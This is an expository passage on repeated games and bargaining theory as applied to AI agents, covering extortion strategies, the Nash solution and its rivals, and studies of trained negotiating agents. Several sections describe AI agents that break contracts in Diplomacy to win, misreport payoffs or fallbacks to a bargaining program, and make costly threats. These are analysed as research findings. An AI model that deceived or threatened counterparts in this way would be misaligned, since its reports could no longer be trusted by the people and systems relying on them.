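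By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can achieve a wide range of average payoffs in equilibrium when a game is repeated infinitely. Any payoff vector in the convex hull of the stage game's payoffs is possible if it gives every player more than its minimax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for subgame-perfect equilibria with discounting, in all two-player games and, under an extra condition, in games with more players.

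For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem covers the part of the kite where both players get more than 1. The corners of this region are (1,1), (3,3), (13/3, 1) and (1, 13/3). Mutual cooperation is only one point in the region, and many others give one player much more than the other.

For example, suppose Column always cooperates, while Row cooperates in the first two rounds of every five and defects in the other three. Row averages (3 + 3 + 5 + 5 + 5)/5 = 4.2 per round and Column averages 1.2. If either deviates from this pattern, both defect forever. Column does badly but would do worse by deviating, so the pattern is an equilibrium once γ reaches about 0.95. Players can sustain an equal arrangement with much less patience, because both have a lot to lose from ending it.

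Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it the predicted outcome. In Rasmusen's (1992) summary of the theorem, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. If we know that two agents are patient and will meet again, we can't predict from that alone whether they will cooperate, exploit one another or fight.

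The difficult part of the proof is giving players a reason to carry out punishments that also hurt them. In Chicken, two drivers can sustain swerving every round, which gives them 6 each, by punishing anyone who goes straight. In the next round both go straight and crash, getting 0 each, and then they return to swerving. A driver who swerves during the punishment gets 2 but causes it to be repeated in the next round. Crashing and then returning to 6 per round is at least as good if γ is at least 1/3. Fudenberg and Maskin use this kind of rule for all two-player games, adjusting the length of the punishment to the game.

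With three or more players, it may be impossible to punish one without punishing everybody. In one example, three players each choose between two options, and each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, but they also get 0, and nobody can compensate them later without rewarding the offender equally. No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average below 1/4. The extra condition rules out such cases by requiring that each player's feasible payoffs can vary independently of the others'.

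### Tit-for-tat and the problem of mistakes

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod identified four properties of successful strategies: never defecting first, retaliating, resuming cooperation once the other player does, and being easy to understand.

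Tit-for-tat never scores more than its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It won the tournaments on total score by cooperating with many partners and limiting its losses against the others. Its punishment is milder than grim trigger's. A player who defects once against it and then cooperates gets 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, instead of 3 in each, and this pays off if γ is below 2/3. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium only if γ is at least 2/3.

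Mistakes are a bigger problem. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections. Another mistake can restore cooperation or tip them into mutual defection. If each move has the same small chance of going wrong, the pair spends a quarter of a long game in each of the four outcomes. However rare the mistakes are, each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss.

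One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Another is win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Pavlov does badly against a partner that always defects, because it cooperates every second round.

Later tournaments suggest that tit-for-tat's success depended on the opponents it faced. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all of the trained strategies won standard tournaments against that collection. But *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments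 and found none that did well across diverse settings.

### Extortion

Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' long-run scores equal. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can also force an unequal relationship between the scores. Each of their strategies depends only on the previous round and consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The partner gains nothing from a longer memory, because for any longer-memory strategy, some one-round strategy produces the same scores.

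Suppose Row wants its average surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times Column's. After each round, we can subtract what Row just did (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) from its probability of cooperating next. Over a long game, these differences must average zero whatever Column does, because Row's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Row can choose its probabilities so that each difference is proportional to its surplus minus three times Column's. That quantity must then also average zero, so Row's average surplus is exactly three times Column's.

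The table shows the calculation. Dividing by 26 keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1.

| Last round (Row, Column) | Row's surplus − 3 × Column's surplus | Row's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| cooperate, defect | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| defect, cooperate | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| defect, defect | 0 | 0 |

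These numbers come from an example by Press and Dyson, who called the strategies zero-determinant because their derivation uses a determinant that equals zero.

If Column always cooperates, only the first and third rows of the table matter. Let f be the share of rounds in which Row cooperates. Then f = (11/13)f + (7/26)(1 − f), which gives f = 7/11. Row averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Column averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. The surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one.

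Column gets its highest score against this strategy by always cooperating, but every increase in its score raises Row's by three times as much. If Column always defects, both end up with 1. Row can demand a larger multiple, but as the multiple grows, Row's best score approaches 13/3 and Column's approaches 1, so Column has less reason to cooperate. A multiple of 1 gives a family of fair strategies that includes tit-for-tat.

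Press and Dyson simulated a Column that repeatedly made small changes to raise its own score against a Row demanding five times Column's surplus. In all ten runs they show, Row ended up with its maximum score, about 3.94, while Column got about 1.59. Holding out gains Column nothing if Row can't or won't change its strategy, but a Column that believes Row might change has a reason to do it. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

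This result depends on Row's strategy being fixed while Column adapts. Row could do better against an unconditional cooperator by always defecting, so the two strategies are not in equilibrium. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) reverses the roles, identifying "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner that adapts to maximise its own payoff ends up offering a fair split. Whichever side can credibly refuse to adapt has the advantage, and the same issue arises with algorithms that take account of how their partners learn.

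Extortioners also do badly against each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so two of them end up defecting every round and get 1 each, as Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. Beating its partners is therefore not enough for a strategy to spread through a population. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that "generous" zero-determinant strategies, which either reach full mutual cooperation or score less than their partner, replace extortionate ones in all but very small populations. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), extortion does better when the two sides come from separate populations, because extortioners then don't play each other.

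People resist extortion even when it costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity, although cooperating would have earned them more in both cases.

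Resistance to extortion is weaker when one side has more power. A player who can replace a partner doesn't need an unusual strategy to get an unequal share. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had this ability. The 13 of them who extorted their partners averaged 27.1 cents, while the 16 who didn't averaged 22.1. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents.

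### When agents have to infer defection

Players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can see who defected, but an agent in a stochastic game sees movements and their consequences, and has to work out whether they amount to defection. If two agents harvest from a shared field and one finds less than expected, the other may have taken too much or the crop may have grown slowly. The agent can compare its partner's actions with what a cooperative policy would have done, or watch for a drop in its own reward, but either test can give false alarms.

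To see what false alarms cost, suppose both agents observe the same signal after each round and defect forever once it sounds. It sounds with probability d if one of them defected and f if neither did. The condition for cooperation changes from γ ≥ 0.5 to

γ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2f).

With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the threshold for γ is about 0.77. If f is half of d or more, cooperation is not an equilibrium however patient the agents are. Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, a false alarm eventually ends it. At γ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, each agent's discounted average payoff is about 2.05, compared with 3 without false alarms.

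Agents can do better if the evidence also shows who defected, because they can then punish the suspect and reward its partner instead of punishing both. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) proves a version of the folk theorem for players who see only public outcomes. Its central condition is that a deviation by one player must never produce the same outcome probabilities as a deviation by another.

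Cooperation also depends on how quickly a partner responds to defection. If a defector gets 5 per step for k steps before its partner responds and 1 per step afterwards, cooperating for 3 per step is at least as good only if γᵏ ≥ 0.5. With γ = 0.99 per step, the partner has to respond within 68 steps. An agent that seems very patient from one step to the next may therefore have no reason to cooperate if an encounter lasts hundreds of steps and its partner can respond only in the next one.

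Punishment also takes more skill in a stochastic game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player only has to choose "defect". To hold a partner to its minimax payoff, the punisher must find a policy that minimises the highest reward the partner can get. If an unskilled punisher can hold the partner only to 2 instead of 1, the threshold for grim trigger rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3. A defector may also have changed the environment before the punishment starts, for instance by taking so much of the crop that little is left to withhold.

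An agent also can't punish its partner if its policy depends only on the current state and that state doesn't reflect what the partner did. Memory makes punishment possible, but training doesn't necessarily teach an agent to punish. Crandall (2005) observes in *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* that traditional reinforcement learning algorithms learn short-sighted strategies in repeated games and get poor results in many of them.

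## The Nash bargaining solution and its rivals

Patient players in a repeated game can sustain many outcomes, and they usually disagree about which is best. If they can talk before they play, they can try to agree on one. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem and describe it with a feasible set, which contains every payoff vector the players could reach by agreement, and a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), which gives their payoffs if they don't agree. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one feasible payoff vector for every such problem.

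In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the feasible set is the kite of average payoffs, and the natural disagreement point is mutual defection at (1,1). The theory normally assumes that agreements are binding, because each player would still gain by defecting from (3,3). Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, suggests limiting the feasible set to the payoffs of correlated equilibria when players can't sign contracts. This leaves nothing to bargain over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, it lowers the most that drivers can get from an even split from 6 each to 5.25 each.

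### Nash's axioms and the product rule

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) listed properties that a reasonable solution should have and proved that only one rule has them all, rather than trying to describe the haggling. Textbooks usually give four properties.

- Efficiency: the solution is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the players get equal payoffs.
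- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of a player's payoffs doesn't change which agreement the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements that the rule did not select become unavailable, it still selects the same one.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the feasible payoffs that maximise

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

considering only agreements that give neither player less than its disagreement payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (3,3) gives a product of 2 × 2 = 4. A little further along the efficient edge, (3.5, 2.25) gives 2.5 × 1.25 = 3.125. The lopsided pattern from the repeated game, in which Row averaged 4.2 and Column 1.2, gives only 3.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. The solution is (3,3).

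The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains over disagreement, and rescales each player's payoff so that disagreement is worth 0 and this agreement is worth 1. No feasible point can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a small step from (1,1) towards it would also be feasible and would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, so it can be enlarged to a square that has one side on this line and is symmetric between the players. In the square, (1,1) is the only choice that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. By independence, the choice stays the same when the added options are removed, and by scale invariance, it stays the same when payoffs are converted back to their original units.

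In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, own nine small items between them and have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, which gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he has few other ways to compensate Jack. If the values were in dollars and they could also exchange cash, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9.

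### Four ways to divide a unit of computing power

Suppose two AI agents have to divide one unit of computing power. Agent 1 takes a share x and gets a payoff of 2x. Agent 2 takes the rest and gets √(1 − x), so a quarter of the unit gives it half of its maximum payoff. If they don't agree, both get 0.

The Nash solution maximises 2x√(1 − x). Squaring this gives 4x²(1 − x), which has its maximum at the same point, x = 2/3.

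*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives another rule from a different set of four axioms. This rule gives each agent the same fraction of the most that agent could gain. Agent 1 could gain at most 2 and agent 2 at most 1, so the rule requires x = √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618. The egalitarian rule makes the gains themselves equal, so 2x = √(1 − x). The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the gains, 2x + √(1 − x).

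| Rule | Agent 1's share | Payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | Nash axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 1.333, 0.577 | none |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 1.236, 0.618 | independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | 0.390 | 0.781, 0.781 | scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | 0.9375 | 1.875, 0.25 | scale invariance |

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules compare one agent's payoff with the other's, so their results depend on the units of each payoff. If agent 1's developer rewrites its reward as x instead of 2x, the agent's preferences stay the same, but its egalitarian share rises from 0.390 to 0.618 and its utilitarian share falls from 0.9375 to 0.75. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares don't change.

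Narahari shows that the Nash solution is also a compromise between equalizing the agents' gains and maximizing their total. If we multiply agent 1's payoff by 3/4 and agent 2's by √3, the Nash agreement gives each agent exactly 1, and no agreement has a higher total. In these units the Nash solution is both egalitarian and utilitarian, and such units exist for every problem in which both agents can gain.

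All four rules select (3,3) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so if AI agents agree to cooperate in that game, researchers can't tell which rule, if any, describes how they bargain. Researchers need games in which the two sides are in different positions.

### Fallbacks and threats

Suppose agent 2 could rent a quarter of a unit elsewhere if the talks failed, so the disagreement point is (0, 0.5). The Nash solution now maximises 2x(√(1 − x) − 0.5). Agent 2's share rises from 1/3 to about 0.59, and agent 1's payoff falls from 1.33 to 0.82. Agent 2 does better without renting anything, because the rule now measures its gains from 0.5 rather than from 0. Its share under the egalitarian solution also rises, from 0.61 to 0.80. The utilitarian rule does not depend on the disagreement point and still assigns agent 2 a payoff of 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by walking away.

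Each agent gets less when the other has a better fallback, so agent 1 has a reason to worsen agent 2's. Suppose agent 1 can commit to blocking the rental if the talks fail, which would lower its own payoff by 0.3. The disagreement point becomes (−0.3, 0), which is worse for both, but agent 1's Nash share rises from 0.41 to 0.62. Agent 1 would gain from making this threat even if carrying it out lowered its payoff by 1.5, which is more than it gets from the original agreement.

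*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where the players' threats determine the disagreement point. Before bargaining, each player chooses a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail. The players then receive the Nash solution for the resulting disagreement point. Since they expect to agree, each judges its threat only by how it affects the agreement. The threats are "rational" if they form a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing threats.

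The theory is simplest when payoffs are in money and the players can pay each other. If the most they can earn together is M, the Nash solution gives player 1

(M + d₁ − d₂)/2.

A player gains exactly as much by lowering the other player's fallback by 1 as by raising their own by 1. Narahari works through the following game from a textbook by Roger Myerson.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
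| Row: up | 10, 0 | −5, 1 |
| Row: down | 0, −5 | 0, 10 |

The most the players can earn together is 10. Column always does better by playing right, so the only equilibrium is (down, right), with payoffs (0,10). How we choose the disagreement point has a large effect on the agreement.

| Disagreement point | Payoffs without agreement | Payoffs with agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
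| Minimax payoffs | 0, 1 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| Rational threats | −5, 1 | 2, 8 |

With rational threats, Row threatens to play up, which would lower Row's payoff by 5 and Column's by 9 compared with the equilibrium. Column would lose more, so it gives Row 2 to avoid this outcome. The calculation splits the game into a shared part and an opposed part. Each player gets the maximum of the shared part, which is 5, plus the value of the opposed part as a zero-sum game, which is −3 for Row and +3 for Column.

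According to Narahari, the right disagreement point depends on what the players can commit to. If they can't commit to anything before the talks fail, the equilibrium payoffs are the best choice. Rational threats suit players who can each commit to one plan, to be carried out no matter who causes the breakdown. Minimax payoffs suit players who can each commit to two plans, one to defend themselves if they rejected the last offer and one to attack if the other side did.

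Row would not want to carry out its threat once talks had failed, because playing up would give it −5 and playing down would give it 0. This is a serious weakness in a game played only once. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's two-stage model a firmer foundation and extend the reasoning to repeated games in which players can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. Later rounds can make it worthwhile to carry out a threat, as with the punishments behind the folk theorem.

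Narahari calls the incentive to act antagonistically before an agreement the "chilling effect". In the model, this incentive affects only how players divide the gains, because they always reach an efficient agreement. In practice, agents or their owners might spend resources on ways to harm each other, and if the talks failed, the outcome would be worse than if nobody had made a threat.

### From axioms to offers

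*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), a RAND Corporation report and an early version of the 1953 paper, describes two ways to derive a solution. One starts from axioms, and the other treats the negotiation as a game in which each player pursues its own interests. If both lead to the same agreement, the axiomatic solution is easier to believe as a prediction.

In Nash's negotiation game, both players simultaneously name the payoff they want. If the two demands are jointly feasible, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise they get their disagreement payoffs. Every efficient agreement that both prefer to disagreement is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would get only the disagreement payoff, and one who asked for less would get less.

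Nash narrowed the possible equilibria by making the players slightly unsure of what is feasible. If the disagreement payoffs are 0 and h is the probability that demands of u₁ and u₂ are compatible, player 1 wants to maximise its expected payoff, u₁h. Because player 1 can't affect u₂, this is equivalent to maximising u₁u₂h, and the same is true for player 2. The demands that maximise u₁u₂h are therefore an equilibrium, and they approach the Nash solution as the uncertainty shrinks.

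The economist Ariel Rubinstein published a more realistic model in 1982, in which the players take turns to make offers until one accepts. Each rejection delays the agreement by a round and so multiplies its value by the discount factor γ. Suppose that they are dividing 1 and that whoever makes an offer can expect to keep v. A player who rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth γv now. The proposer should therefore offer exactly γv and keep the rest, so v = 1 − γv, which gives

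v = 1/(1 + γ).

The responder accepts at once and gets γ/(1 + γ). The first mover gets two thirds at γ = 0.5 and 0.526 at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the split approaches one half each, which is the Nash solution when both payoffs are proportional to money.

The same reasoning applies to the division of computing power. Agent 1 proposes a share for itself that leaves agent 2 just willing to accept, and agent 2 does the same when it is the proposer. The conditions are

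√(1 − x) = γ√(1 − y) and 2y = γ · 2x,

where x is the share agent 1 proposes for itself and y is the share that agent 2 would leave it. The solution is x = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ + γ²). At γ = 0.9, agent 1 gets 0.70 if it moves first and 0.63 if agent 2 does. The Nash share of 0.667 lies between them, and both offers approach it as γ nears 1. The product of payoffs is in fact the same for both offers. Moving from agent 1's offer to agent 2's multiplies agent 1's payoff by γ and divides agent 2's by γ. As the two offers approach each other, they close in on the point between them where the product is largest.

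This result assumes that both players are equally patient. If the first mover has a discount factor of γ₁ and the responder has γ₂, the first mover gets (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂) of the money. A first mover with a discount factor of 0.9 gets only 0.345 of the money against a responder with 0.95, so a modest difference in patience can outweigh the advantage of going first.

Players may also want to agree quickly because the talks could collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which delay lowers the players' payoffs with one in which each rejection carries a risk of breakdown. Each model has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, which approaches the Nash solution as the loss from each delay, or the risk of breakdown, becomes negligible.

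The reason for agreeing still matters because it affects the disagreement point. If the talks might collapse and leave agent 2 with its rented quarter of a unit, the fallback payoff of 0.5 belongs in the formula and raises agent 2's share to 0.59. Suppose instead that the talks never collapse by accident, the agents get nothing while they argue, and agent 2 can rent only by walking out. Very patient agents would then agree on a payoff of 0.577 for agent 2 even without the fallback, so its threat to leave for 0.5 isn't credible and its share stays at 1/3.

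Rasmusen offers another explanation of even splits. In this model, each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the chance that bargaining breaks down. The player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the split towards one half.

### Do irrelevant alternatives matter?

Suppose a data centre's rules cap agent 1 at two thirds of the computing power. The Nash solution doesn't change, so agent 1 gets the most it could have, while agent 2 gets a third even though it could have had everything. The cap lowers agent 1's best possible payoff from 2 to 4/3, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reduces its share from 0.618 to 0.48.

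Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would agree on a bargain with every option open, they should also be willing to rule out some other options in advance. The objection is that extreme options can be bargaining chips. A negotiator may offer to give up an unreasonable demand if the other side gives up one of its own, so losing such a demand should weaken the negotiator's position. In Rubinstein's model it does not, because very patient players propose only divisions close to the Nash solution. Independence is therefore easier to defend as a prediction about patient, well-informed bargainers than as a principle of fairness.

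Kalai and Smorodinsky propose monotonicity as an alternative. If agent 1's best possible payoff stays the same, and agent 2 can now get at least as much as before for every payoff agent 1 might demand, then agent 2 should not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose the options are (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) and mixtures of them, and both agents get 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution selects (0.75, 0.75). Adding the option (1, 0.7) does not reduce what agent 2 could get for any given payoff to agent 1, but the Nash solution now selects the new option and agent 2 loses 0.05. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both agents about 0.77 after the change. An agent that bargains under the Nash rule may therefore have a reason to hide or block an improvement.

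### Risk aversion and misreported payoffs

Agent 2's square root can also represent risk aversion. Agent 2 values a guaranteed quarter of the unit at 0.5, the same as a coin toss for the whole unit, while agent 1 would need a guaranteed half to give up the same coin toss. If both payoffs were proportional to computing power, the Nash solution would be an equal division, so risk aversion reduces agent 2's share from a half to a third. Narahari gives the same example with 30 million rupees, of which the risk-averse player gets 10 million.

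This penalty for risk aversion makes sense as a prediction if the talks might break down, because a player who fears ending up with nothing will accept less. It is harder to justify as fair. Agent 2's payoff may also level off because its task needs only a few processors, and the formula treats this the same as a dislike of gambling. When the agreement itself carries risk, a risk-averse player may even get a better deal than a risk-neutral one.

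Nash assumed that each player fully knows the other's preferences. If a program instead applies his rule to whatever payoffs the agents report, they have an incentive to lie. Agent 2 can report 1 − x instead of √(1 − x). The program then divides the unit equally, and agent 2's true payoff rises from 0.577 to 0.707. More generally, suppose the agents report payoffs of xᵃ and (1 − x)ᵇ, where neither exponent may exceed 1, so that no agent can claim to enjoy risk. Agent 1's share is a/(a + b), so each agent does best to report an exponent of 1 whatever the other reports. The division is therefore always equal, and the program learns nothing about the agents' true preferences from their reports.

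Agents can also lie about their fallbacks. If agent 2 has no alternative but convinces the program that it has one worth 0.5, it gets 0.59 of the unit. This is a practical problem for systems that aim for the Nash solution. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) proposes a generative model that suggests near-Nash divisions for AI negotiators. The model's inputs include each agent's disagreement point and priorities, so an owner who misstated them could shift the division in their own favour.

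### Private information can prevent a deal

So far the players have always reached an efficient agreement, and only its terms were in doubt. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this can be impossible when each side has private information. Suppose one agent owns a block of computing time that is worth c to it, and another agent values the block at v. Each knows only its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Efficiency requires them to trade whenever v is greater than c. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no procedure can achieve this if both agents act in their own interest, both take part voluntarily, and nobody else puts in money.

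The buyer gains by understating v and the seller gains by overstating c. One way to remove these incentives is to charge the buyer c and pay the seller v whenever they trade. An agent's report then affects whether the trade happens but not the price that agent faces. However, the buyer and the seller each gain v − c, so together they gain twice what the trade creates, and an outsider has to supply the difference. In this example the subsidy averages 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that other payment schemes can't avoid a subsidy either.

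A simple procedure without a subsidy is for both agents to submit a price in secret and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the block is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the buyer offers about 0.48, the seller asks for about 0.52, and they miss a trade that would have created a gain of 0.2. On average they achieve 84% of the possible gains, and no unsubsidised procedure can do better in this example.

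The theorem requires that it be uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile. If the buyer's lowest possible value were above the seller's highest, both would always accept a fixed price between the two.

Taking turns to make offers doesn't get around the theorem, which applies to every procedure. *Bargaining With Two-Sided Incomplete Information* analyses an alternating-offer model in which both sides have private information, the gains from trade are uncertain and an offer may reveal what the proposer knows. In Rubinstein's model, where both sides know everything, the responder accepts the first offer. When costs are private, a seller with a high cost may have to reject reasonable offers for a while, because waiting reduces its gains and so distinguishes it from a seller that only claims to have a high cost. The delay uses up part of the total gains from trade.

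## How trained agents bargain

Bargaining theory assumes that players know which agreements are possible and what each one is worth. AI agents usually have to estimate both, and they may have learned to bargain in ways unrelated to the theory. Researchers compare the agents' behavior with the theory by measuring how much of the available gain the agents achieve together and how they divide it.

### Diplomacy agents that used the Nash solution

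Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players can negotiate before each turn, and then they all move at once. A player's units can support another player's attack, so two players often gain by coordinating. Each player has at least 10²¹ legal moves per turn, so it is impractical to list every possible agreement.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them a way to make contracts. In the more successful version, a contract fixes every move that two agents will make in the next turn. Each agent can propose one contract to each of the others, and a contract takes effect only if both sides choose it over their other options. To evaluate a contract, an agent simulates the next turn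 with and without it and estimates each side's chance of winning from the resulting positions. It then uses the Nash bargaining solution to choose from a sample of contracts, with the estimates for playing without a contract as the disagreement point.

Agents that could make these contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that played the same way but couldn't negotiate. With a simpler contract, in which two agents only promised not to attack each other, they won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate. Much of it came from leaving those that couldn't worse off, because the Nash solution was based only on the payoffs of the two parties to each contract.

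These contracts were binding, but Diplomacy's rules allow players to break promises. When Kramár and colleagues allowed this too, agents that broke contracts won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them. Punishment reduced the problem, as it does in repeated games. Once most agents retaliated against partners that broke contracts, simple deal-breakers won less often than agents that kept their word. A deal-breaker that optimised its behaviour against retaliating agents broke contracts very rarely, though it still had a slight advantage. Retaliation disadvantages the agent that carries it out, so agents that keep learning may stop retaliating.

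### Cooperative agents with different ideas of fairness

The Diplomacy negotiators all used the same rule to choose between contracts. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when agents use different rules. Their simplest example is a lopsided battle of the sexes, in which two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert.

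| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that maximises the total payoff chooses Bach, because 5 is more than 4. An agent that maximises the lower of the two payoffs chooses Stravinsky, because 2 is more than 1. The Nash solution is to toss a shared coin, which gives an average of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three outcomes are efficient, and each follows from a reasonable principle. But if Row's agent maximises the total and Column's agent maximises the lower payoff, they go to different concerts and both get nothing, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

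Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. It also needn't arise if the two concerts are worth (3,2) and (2,3), because every rule that treats the players alike then leads to a fair coin toss. In a lopsided game, such rules can still exclude some efficient outcomes. For example, none of them would favor (1,11) over (15,10). But they may leave several outcomes that reasonable people could defend.

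Stastny and colleagues tested this in four environments. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have an obvious cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The remaining two environments, the repeated concert game and a modified Coin Game, leave room for disagreement. In the modified Coin Game, the agents earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more from these coins. A rule that favours equality lets the other agent sometimes take a different coin for itself.

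The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. The first is a form of tit-for-tat for stochastic games. It learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and a punishment policy that it uses when the partner seems to defect. Some of these agents maximised the total payoff, and others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. The second algorithm, LOLA, has no explicit welfare measure but takes account of how its partner learns.

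In the two environments with an obvious cooperative outcome, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated when they met. In the other two, pairs from separate runs did slightly worse than agents trained together if both followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different rules. The evidence for LOLA is weaker in the modified Coin Game because nearly all LOLA agents there learned something close to the equal outcome, so they had little to disagree about.

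To address this, Stastny and colleagues gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of acceptable rules instead of one. Before punishing a partner, an agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another rule in the agent's own set. If it does, the agent picks again at random from the set. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. The table gives the results for the modified Coin Game, on a scale where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the rules.

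| First agent accepts | Second agent: total only | Second agent: equality only | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation fell to 0.12 in only one of the two mismatched pairings. A likely reason is that the rules conflict only when the agent that benefits less follows the equality rule. That agent occasionally takes a coin for itself, and its partner treats this as defection and punishes it. When the rules are swapped, the agent that benefits less never takes the extra coins, so its partner has no reason to punish it. In the pairing that failed, making either agent flexible restored most of the cooperation.

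An agent that accepts either rule can be exploited, because it will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between flexibility and exploitability is unavoidable. Suppose that "always Bach" and "always Stravinsky" each have a pair of policies that form an equilibrium. If Row's Bach policy averaged more than 2 against Column's Stravinsky policy, Row would gain by switching to it in the Stravinsky equilibrium, so that would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Column can't average more than 1. Two agents that stick to different equilibria can therefore get at most (2,1), and they may get much less if they punish each other. An agent can do better against such partners only by giving way, which other partners can exploit.

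### When developers choose agents separately

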